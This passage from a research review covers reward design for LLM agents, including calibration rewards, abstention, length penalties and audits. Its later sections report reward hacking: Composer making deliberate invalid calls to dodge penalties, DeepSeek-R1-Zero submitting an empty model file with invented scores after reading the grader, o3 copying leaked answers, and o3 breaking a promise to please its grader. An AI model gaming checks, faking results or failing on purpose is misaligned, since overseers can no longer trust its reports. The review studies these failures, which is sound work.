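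Xuan and colleagues tested none of this directly. They showed that two other rewards avoid the loss, but k = 1/3 both separates right answers from wrong ones at zero confidence and removes the early push, so the comparison can't say which matters. The losses also don't follow difficulty in the way a flat slope would suggest. The 3B agent lost least on HotpotQA, its hardest test. (Average accuracy is a crude guide here, since it hides how p varies from question to question.)

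### The same reward without tools

Damani and colleagues got much better results from RLCR with a 7B model and no tools. They trained the model on a version of HotpotQA that supplies paragraphs with each question but leaves out some of the relevant ones, so the model sometimes has to answer from incomplete evidence. A separate run used mathematics problems.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on other subjects (%) | Calibration error on other subjects |
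|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Success only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Success only | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

The HotpotQA result counts against the explanation based on early overconfidence. Before training, the model answered 39.7% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.53, for an average RLCR reward of −0.13. Giving up would have earned a higher reward here too, yet accuracy rose by more than 20 points.

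Most of the calibration gain came from the reward rather than from having the model analyze its uncertainty. When the success-only model wrote such an analysis before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis. RLCR answers averaged 249 tokens with the analysis and 113 without it, so a token penalty would discourage it.

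In one variation, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis before training it with RLCR on mathematics. This gave the best calibration of all, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward from abstention thresholds and used it, among other rewards, to train a 4B model on mathematics. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when a model abstains below a confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test, the improvement was 0.806 on a log scale for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. The larger improvement means that the small model was better at selecting which answers to withhold, not that it solved more problems.

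They also compared stated confidence with the value that PPO's second model, the critic, predicts at the last token. Under a success-only reward, this value estimates the chance of being right. It was a strong baseline, even without a confidence reward.

### A less favourable re-run, and RL-ARC

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained several models on mathematics with RLCR and found that it usually lowered accuracy compared with success-only training. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with success-only training, while Qwen3 8B scored 66.0% and 66.6%. The drop was much larger for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with success-only training. On other subjects, however, RLCR beat success-only training for both 8B models.

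Their own method asks for two confidence values: q for the answer, as before, and r for the reasoning that led to it. The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty:

right answer: a(q − r)²

wrong answer: br²

Because the weights a and b are positive, a right answer earns the highest reward when the model is confident in both its answer and its reasoning, and a wrong answer is penalized more if the model was confident in its reasoning.

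| Model | Reward | Accuracy, mathematics (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Success only | 56.9 | 0.40 | 47.6 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLCR | 54.8 | 0.22 | 46.0 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RL-ARC | 56.5 | 0.18 | 47.3 | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B | Success only | 59.5 | 0.35 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B | RLCR | 52.1 | 0.29 | 42.1 | 0.28 |
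| Llama 8B | RL-ARC | 56.7 | 0.25 | 43.3 | 0.19 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost, even though it has the same overlap. Under RL-ARC, a right answer and a wrong one both earn 0 at q = r = 0, and the incentive to improve from a low chance of success is no stronger than under RLCR. The overlap therefore can't explain all of RLCR's loss in these runs.

The extra penalty also makes the reward improper. With a = b = 1, a model with an even chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 40% for its answer and 20% for its reasoning. If a model starts out overconfident, rewarding understatement can still improve its measured calibration. The ablation on other subjects is consistent with this: the penalty on wrong answers alone lowered Qwen2.5 7B's calibration error from 0.20 to 0.15, while the penalty on right answers alone left it at 0.21.

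When the wrong-answer penalty applies alone, a model could avoid it by always stating r = 0 and leaving q unchanged. Calibration improved anyway, which suggests that the model doesn't set the two numbers independently, so lowering one also lowers the other.

Like all the other rewards in these experiments, RL-ARC still checks every answer against a reference. A reward for certainty alone would score a confident wrong answer as highly as a confident right one, so it could improve accuracy only if the model already tended to be more certain when it was right.

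### Rewards that pay for failure

Tan and colleagues tested what happens when a reward does favour failing on purpose. They trained three small models, without tools, on two mathematics datasets (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA with its source paragraphs, and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. Their main training algorithm was Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of rewards.

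They looked for deliberate failure in three ways. They compared accuracy with that of a success-only model at each level of difficulty, measured how often the model abstained, and read its answers. Late in training with hackable rewards, the 3B Qwen2.5 model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These are some of its accuracies, in %:

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA modified, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
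|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier score alone (hackable) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Success plus logarithmic score (hackable) | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| k = 2 (hackable) | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| k = 1 (safe) | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Brier-log hybrid (safe) | 31.7 | 33.1 | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 64.4 |

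Training with the Brier score alone left the model unable to answer, as the theory predicts. With k = 2, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell by 16% of its original level on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The reward should produce this larger drop on harder questions. The logarithmic reward did more damage, as expected, because giving up has the higher expected reward until p reaches about 0.65 instead of 0.5.

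But the models didn't follow the incentives closely. On DeepMath, k = 2 drove accuracy to zero even on easy problems, which the success-only model solved 53% of the time. Some of those problems must have had a better than even chance of being solved, and giving up on them lowers the reward. On hard BigMath problems, where the success rate was 32%, the model lost almost no accuracy. Accuracy on the ordinary HotpotQA hardly changed either, which fits with Damani and colleagues, who earlier found no hacking there with a logarithmic reward. A developer who tested a hackable reward on one dataset could easily conclude that it was harmless.

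The safe rewards mostly did little or no harm to performance. With k = 1, the 3B model scored at most about two points below success-only training on any dataset or difficulty level. The logarithmic reward with its weight cut to about 0.19 was also harmless, as predicted by the calculation that assumes a minimum confidence.

The Brier-log hybrid is the exception. On DeepMath, it lost 20 points on easy problems, 17 on medium ones and 13 on hard ones, even though honest effort maximizes its expected reward. When the stated confidence q is near zero, the hybrid rewards a right answer only about q more than a wrong one, half the difference under RLCR. That weak incentive could explain the loss, which is probably the best evidence for the flat-slope account outside search agents. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and the hybrid lost less than three points on the others.

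As expected, the models' stated confidence was most inflated after success-only training, and this overconfidence generally shrank as the rewards became more like the hybrid. Qwen3 4B on DeepMath was an exception, which Tan and colleagues attribute to many badly formatted answers.

### When the model may decline

Letting the model openly decline for a reward of 0 turns out to be fragile, though it seems cleaner than having it give a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with such a rule on a mix of easy and hard factual questions, where answering everything would lose points on average.

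Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. The model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right when the researchers forced it to answer, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median probability stayed at 1.000, which showed that the model had learned to refuse hard questions and that the refusals had spread to the easy ones.

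Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it can't be relied on to prevent this collapse. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull weakens as the probability of answering falls, at the same rate as the reward signal. A 7B model also collapsed by step 10 and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

GRPO can worsen this problem. Once the model refuses most of the time, a group of G responses contains at most one answer. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then gives that answer an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty for an error. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right, even if the developer set the penalty so that it should answer only when that chance is above 90%.

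Che and colleagues recommend requiring an answer during training, scoring the model's confidence, and applying a threshold only when people use the model. With twice as much weight on success as on the Brier score (k = 1/2), the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. But they read the confidence from the model's internal state rather than having the model write it out, so the result may not carry over to agents that state a number.

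*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that search agents drift towards "lazy refusal" because writing a refusal is easier than carrying out a multi-step search. To counter this, it ties the reward for refusing a question to an estimate of the model's chance of answering it, and lowers that reward when a batch contains too many refusals.

### MASH: turning searches into abstentions

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *MASH*, get an agent to abstain without rewarding it for abstaining. They train it with a reward that multiplies success by a factor that falls with each search, so the agent learns to search only when it doesn't know the answer. They then take the search tool away and treat any attempt to search as "I don't know".

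An ideal agent answers from memory if its chance of being right exceeds the reward it expects from searching. If one search halves the reward and leads to a right answer 60% of the time, the agent should answer from memory when its chance of being right is above 30%. This threshold depends on how good the search engine is and how much each search reduces the reward, but not on how much an error would hurt the user.

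The agent needed two additions to learn this. In the first experiments, it often ended up always searching or never searching. So Gul and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 example trajectories with a random number of searches, over a third of which ended in a wrong answer. These examples taught the model to vary how often it searched, but not when searching was worthwhile. The second addition was in their strictest penalty, which gives no reward to a search if another attempt in the group answered correctly from memory.

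| Training, 3B model | NQ accuracy (%) | Searches | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (no price) | 57.3 | 1.00 | 56.3 | 3.00 |
| OTC-PO | 58.9 | 1.00 | 44.8 | 0.81 |
| MASH, strict penalty | 56.4 | 0.64 | 53.3 | 1.10 |

On NQ, the MASH agent answered 36% of the questions from memory and got 57.4% of those right, about the same as the 55.8% it got right after one search. It had evidently learned which answers it knew. Without the search tool, it abstained on 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and on 19% of those that it always got right. The OTC-PO agent searched on every NQ question, so removing its search tool would have made it abstain every time.

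Gul and colleagues also trained an agent with an explicit rule that gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. Within 25 steps it was abstaining on every question in all three datasets, as one would expect from Che and colleagues' analysis.

MASH did less well as a baseline in the experiments of Xuan and colleagues. On NQ, it raised the 7B agent's accuracy from 61.1% to 67.0% but lowered the 4B agent's from 45.7% to 36.3%, and the 4B agent's calibration error rose from 0.452 to 0.543. The 3B agent hardly changed. The MASH reward doesn't score stated confidence, so there was little reason to expect it to become accurate. Xuan and colleagues also kept the search tool available, so their comparison doesn't test abstention, which is what MASH is for. It does show that if users will read the stated confidence, training has to score it as well as penalize searches.

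### From single answers to agents

Two of these studies trained the same 3B model, Qwen2.5 Instruct, with the same RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy without tools, while Xuan and colleagues saw accuracy on NQ fall by almost half with a search tool. The studies also used different questions and different versions of GRPO, so the tool may not explain the difference. Nobody has yet tested one model with and without search while keeping the questions and algorithm the same.

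There are three reasons to expect agents to be more vulnerable than models without tools. Search makes the model more confident in wrong answers, which lowers the reward for attempting an answer until its confidence falls. GRPO also discourages good searches in failed trajectories. Finally, giving up saves a model without tools only some reasoning, but it saves an agent a series of searches, which matters most when each call is penalized.

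Single-turn experiments are more useful for ruling rewards out than for showing that they will work on agents. A reward that favors deliberate failure does so whether or not the agent has tools, because it depends only on the stated confidence and the outcome. If such a reward ruins a model that only has to answer a question, as k = 2 did on DeepMath, there is little point in trying it on an agent. A good single-turn result gives much weaker assurance. RLCR did well in single-turn experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, but it failed on two of the three search agents, even on the questions they had trained for.

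## Company reports and audits of finished agents

Companies train far larger agents than those in most of the experiments described so far, and do so on practical work. A few have published what they penalize those agents for. Cursor's March 2026 report on its coding model Composer 2 gives the fullest account.

### Cursor's curved penalty

Cursor combines the effort in an attempt into a single number, x, which is a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty is

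((1 + ax)^(1 − b) − 1) / (a(1 − b))

where a and b control the curvature. If b is 0, the penalty is simply x, and every unit of effort costs the same. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, an illustrative choice, it becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1), which rises ever more slowly.

| Effort so far, x | Total penalty | Approximate cost of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.10 |

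A straight-line penalty with the same total at x = 99 would add 0.18 for every unit, so the curve penalizes each extra unit in a short attempt much more heavily. Cursor reasons that users notice a wasted step more when a request needs only a few tool calls than when it needs hundreds.

More effort is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by more than it adds to the penalty, and here each unit of effort adds less than the one before. This makes the penalty gentler on hard tasks, where a flat penalty per unit can make giving up the best policy. But the added penalty depends on how much effort the agent has already spent, not on how much the task needs. An agent that has wasted 99 units on an easy request is penalized as little for the next unit as an agent that has spent 99 on a difficult one. And because the first calls add the most to the penalty, the curve gives an agent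 more reason to avoid a call that helps only if another follows.

Cursor does not say whether the penalty also applies to failed attempts. If it does, a quick failure gets a higher reward than a slow one. The gap is only the difference between their penalties, because Cursor doesn't divide by the spread of rewards in a group.

### What Composer 2 learned

Cursor says the penalty taught the model some particularly efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. This is plausible given the formula. An agent that opens four files one at a time makes four calls in four turns. If it requests all four at once, it still makes four calls but needs only one turn, so x falls. A penalty on calls alone would be the same for both attempts.

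Other features of the training could have changed how long the model works. Cursor started from an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and rewarded coding style and communication as well as correct solutions. Later in training, Cursor favoured harder tasks, identified partly by how many turns and thinking tokens they took. Any trend in the length of attempts would therefore reflect both the penalty and the harder tasks.

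The finished Composer 2 model scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own coding sessions, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Composer 2's attempts there were about as long as other models', so its low cost per task is probably due more to being cheap to run than to unusually short attempts.

During training, Cursor also saw the model start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such habits, and it doesn't attribute them to the length penalty. The penalty could conceivably have encouraged both. If thinking tokens have a higher weight than tokens in tool calls, moving reasoning into a comment lowers the penalty, because the comment is part of the tool call that edits the file. Similarly, one terminal command can replace several separate calls. But either habit could also arise without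 a penalty, and only a second training run without one could settle the question.

### Escaping a bad score in live use

Cursor also trains Composer on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and can release a new version every five hours. Two of the problems it reports resemble the deliberate failure that some confidence rewards encourage, although Composer was not stating its confidence.

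At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail the task, which let it avoid the negative reward. Discarding an attempt has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero, so an invalid call is better than a genuine attempt whose expected advantage is negative. To exploit this selectively, the model needed some internal estimate of its chance of success, even though nobody had trained it to report one. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

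In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so the model couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Users want such questions when a request is ambiguous, but this reward kept favoring questions over risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Similarly, when the small model that Che and colleagues trained could decline to answer, its refusals spread from hard questions to easy ones.

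Live training improved Composer 1.5 overall. In a test with users, its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues mention no length penalty, so the lower latency may come from users' reactions to slow responses or from an undescribed reward term.

### One reward for hundreds of calls

A single final reward contains little information about any one call. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The error hardly affects the final reward. A fixed penalty per call doesn't help either, since it penalizes the invalid call and the useful ones equally.

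To correct a mistake, Cursor inserts a hint at the turn where it happened, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. Cursor then trains the model, on that turn only, to produce similar probabilities without the hint. It used this method on behaviours ranging from coding style to communication. Cursor also reports better "effort calibration" in Composer 2.5, but doesn't say how much of that came from hints and how much from a penalty.

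Better feedback on single turns didn't stop the model from finding workarounds. For some training tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a program and rewarded the model for restoring it. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Neither workaround looks like an attempt to save effort, so a length penalty probably didn't cause them.

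### A looser penalty at DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, comes close to comparing two strengths of length penalty. DeepSeek trained its main model on reasoning and agent tasks with an outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. Like Cursor, it subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the spread. It also trained a variant, Speciale, with a reduced length penalty. The table gives accuracy in %, with average output tokens in brackets.

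| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Speciale | Extra tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5 (19,000) | 99.2 (27,000) | 120,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 (16,000) | 88.7 (27,000) | 200,000 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16,000) | 96.0 (23,000) | 240,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1 (21,000) | 30.6 (35,000) | 250,000 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 (7,000) | 85.7 (16,000) | 270,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3 (27,000) | 84.5 (45,000) | 290,000 |

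(HMMT, AIME and IMOAnswerBench test competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA consists of science questions. The last column is approximate because DeepSeek rounds its token counts.)

Speciale was more accurate than the main model on every test and used between 42% and 129% more tokens. DeepSeek attributes the main model's lower scores to its length constraint, which the company chose to reduce cost and delay. But the length penalty wasn't the only difference, because DeepSeek also trained Speciale on reasoning data alone and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. The comparison also covers reasoning tokens, not tool calls.

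DeepSeek found that when its main model used tools, it often checked its own work redundantly despite the length penalty. This made some attempts too long for the model's context window of 128,000 tokens and lowered its scores. The tools and environments in those tests had not appeared in training, so the model may have learned to be brief only on the kinds of task where the penalty applied. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, at least a fifth of the cases also exceeded the window. Managing the context to make room raised the score from 51.4% to 67.6% without any change to the reward.

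### Shorter, then longer again

The effect of a penalty can also change during training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training a model to be as accurate as possible subject to a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer. It then began to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Meta calls this stage thought compression and attributes it to the penalty. The model's solutions then grew longer again, and its results improved further.

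This sequence would make sense if more thinking eventually added little to the model's success, so that the penalty became the main influence. Algorithms that divide by the spread of rewards would strengthen this effect, because more groups would contain only successes. Meta doesn't identify its algorithm or publish a run without the penalty, so this is only a possible explanation. In any case, a developer who measured length during the compression stage would underestimate how much the finished model thinks.

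### Rewards for doing more

Some developers reward an agent for using more resources. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.5, did so to get its agent to work in parallel. In the system that *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes, an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and only the orchestrator learns. Its reward is

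task performance + λ₁ × (bonus for launching sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished)

The first bonus is meant to keep the orchestrator from settling into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. With that bonus alone, the orchestrator could launch many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, so the second bonus rewards it for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot lowered the weights of both bonuses to zero over the course of training, so they encouraged early exploration without changing which behaviour the final reward favoured. A permanent penalty on tool calls, by contrast, still affects which behaviour is favoured at the end of training.

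Moonshot limits effort by counting critical steps, which measure waiting time rather than total computation. At each stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The critical steps come to 31, while the total is 53. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps lowers the count to 16 and leaves the total at 53. Adding ten more sub-agents that take 15 steps each would keep the count at 16 but almost quadruple the total.

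On broad searches, the parallel system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its F1 score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. It is hard to tell how much the two bonuses contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls this the clearest published example of such a reward, but finds too little detail on the optimizer, data and ablations for others to reproduce it. The survey also describes the first bonus as a reward for real speed-up over serial work, while Moonshot describes it as a reward for launching sub-agents, and an agent could behave quite differently under the two.

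A developer can also penalize an agent for using its tools too little. *AgentJet* (2026), which presents a training framework, includes an agent that writes financial research reports and can make up to 30 tool calls. The agent loses 1.0 in reward for making no calls, 0.5 for making one or two, and nothing for making three or more. The other parts of the reward have weights that add up to 1, so if each score is at most 1, a report written without any tool calls can't earn more than zero. The rule blocks call-count collapse, but the agent could satisfy it with three pointless calls.

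### Removable calls on GAIA

None of these companies has published two training runs that differ only in the penalty, and most developers don't disclose their rewards. Auditors can rarely trace a finished agent's behaviour to one term of the reward as a result. An agent that skips checks may have learned to do so from a length penalty, from a grader that ignored the checks, or from its example transcripts.

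The GAIA audit by Ye and colleagues classed 68.0% of finished agents' tool calls as removable. A judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, labeled the calls one by one and found removable ones in 183 of the 221 trajectories, with an average of 5.7 in each of them.

| Kind of waste | Share of the 183 trajectories | Share of those with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that add no new information | 90.7% | 42.2% |
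| Repeats of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Searches made while ignoring a useful clue | 41.5% | 73.7% |

(A trajectory can contain more than one kind.)

In one trajectory, the 9B agent made 20 calls, only five of which advanced the task. Six of its searches returned a link to a World Bank table with the figures it needed, but the agent never opened the table. It reached the call limit without giving an answer. A simple penalty on calls would have shortened this failed attempt, but the agent needed to use a call to open the table.

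The high error rates don't prove that waste causes wrong answers, since a hard question can lead to both. But the waste still adds a lot of computation. On average, the 9B agent wrote only about 1,900 tokens per GAIA question and received 13,100 from its tools. Because the context grows with each turn, the model processed 104,400 tokens in total.

These results depend heavily on the judge. Ye and colleagues compared its labels with a mechanical rule for spotting near-duplicate calls, using 7,964 calls from a separate set of runs. The rule flagged 1,307 calls, and the judge had marked 99.8% of these as removable. This agreement is reassuring for near-duplicates, which are easy to recognize, but it doesn't show whether the judge's less obvious decisions are right.

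A judge that reads the whole trajectory can also mark a search as useless because it found nothing, even though the agent couldn't have known that beforehand. The judge counts repeated confirmation of an established fact as waste, but some checks are worth making if the agent has to state its confidence accurately. For both reasons, 68.0% is probably higher than the share of calls that an ideal penalty would remove.

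### How often models guess

If developers reward calibration, or penalize wrong answers more than abstentions, their models should guess less often. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess with its AA-Omniscience test. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm counts how many it answered wrongly instead of declining.

A model that only maximized its success rate would always guess, so its attempt rate would be 100%. A lower attempt rate suggests that something in the model's training or instructions favours declining, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a confidence reward, a penalty for errors or a set of example refusals.

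It also does not give the share of all answers that are wrong. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and answers 60% of the rest incorrectly gives 12 wrong answers. A model that gets 30 right and answers 10% of the rest incorrectly gives 7. The second model makes fewer errors but leaves 63 questions unanswered.

### Skipped checks and faked steps

An agent penalised for tool calls might skip the checks that a task requires. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often 13 models took such shortcuts. The models worked on tasks that could be solved honestly, such as analysing logs and training a small classifier. A program recorded every command and file access and looked for six kinds of exploit.

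Sequence manipulation was the most common kind of exploit, at 31% of the total. It covers skipping required checks, inventing intermediate results and marking unfinished steps as complete. Thaman doesn't give a separate figure for skipped checks. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the program that checked submissions, worked out that the program never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented scores. Its reasoning described this as a sensible priority given the limited time.

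Other exploits used information left accessible to the model. OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it found a file containing the answers and copied them in two calls. With a length penalty of 0.05 per call, copying would earn 0.30 more reward than extracting the identifiers from the log, as long as the grader didn't notice. The penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to take a shortcut that already works.

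The benchmark also has harder versions of its tasks, where the honest solution takes more work but the same shortcuts are available. Successful honest attempts used a median of 12 calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. The table gives the share of runs with an exploit for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
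| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

All 13 models took more shortcuts on the hard tasks. This fits the idea that agents cheat when honest work takes too much effort, but the hard versions also had tighter time and memory limits and more hidden checks. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits rose sharply once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent, so the agent can't verify its result there.

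Of the benchmark's comparisons, the one between the two DeepSeek models comes closest to showing what causes shortcuts. The models share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The large gap between them suggests that reinforcement learning can encourage shortcuts, but their later training differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to a length penalty or any other reward term.

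The lowest exploit rates should be treated with caution. Thaman's description implies about 275 scored results per model, or roughly 69 for each of the four task families, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4% in a family. But the reported rates for DeepSeek-V3 in individual families are 0.4% to 0.8%, which the described sample can't produce. The large gaps between models are more believable than the differences among the lowest rates. The models are also older, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

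Protecting the grader with stricter checks and restricted file access reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. A developer who plans to penalize tool calls therefore has good reason to secure the grader first.

### Siding with the grader

These audits measure what agents do, which doesn't show whether an honest-looking agent is following the user's wishes or only doing what it expects a grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader wants and comparing how the copies behaved.

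Training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, gave each copy its beliefs. In one test, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might recognize the test. If the documents had covered only the grader, the model might have concluded that its developers wanted the same thing.

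The agents then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
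| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint did before reading the documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone. In log-odds, which allow for rates close to 0% or 100%, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

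Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model chose the option the grader preferred more often as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

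In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught the model to cheat on tests.

The two o3 checkpoints come from the same run, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effects of training than comparing different companies' models. The change still can't be attributed to one part of the reward, and the checkpoints aren't the o3 that OpenAI released.

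Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs about coding style and honesty, but their method could also test how penalties on tool calls affect an agent. One copy of the agent would learn that its grader penalizes calls while users want thorough checks, and the other would learn that the grader rewards thorough checks while users want fewer calls. If the first copy made fewer checks than the second, the agent would be following the grader's preferences over the users'.
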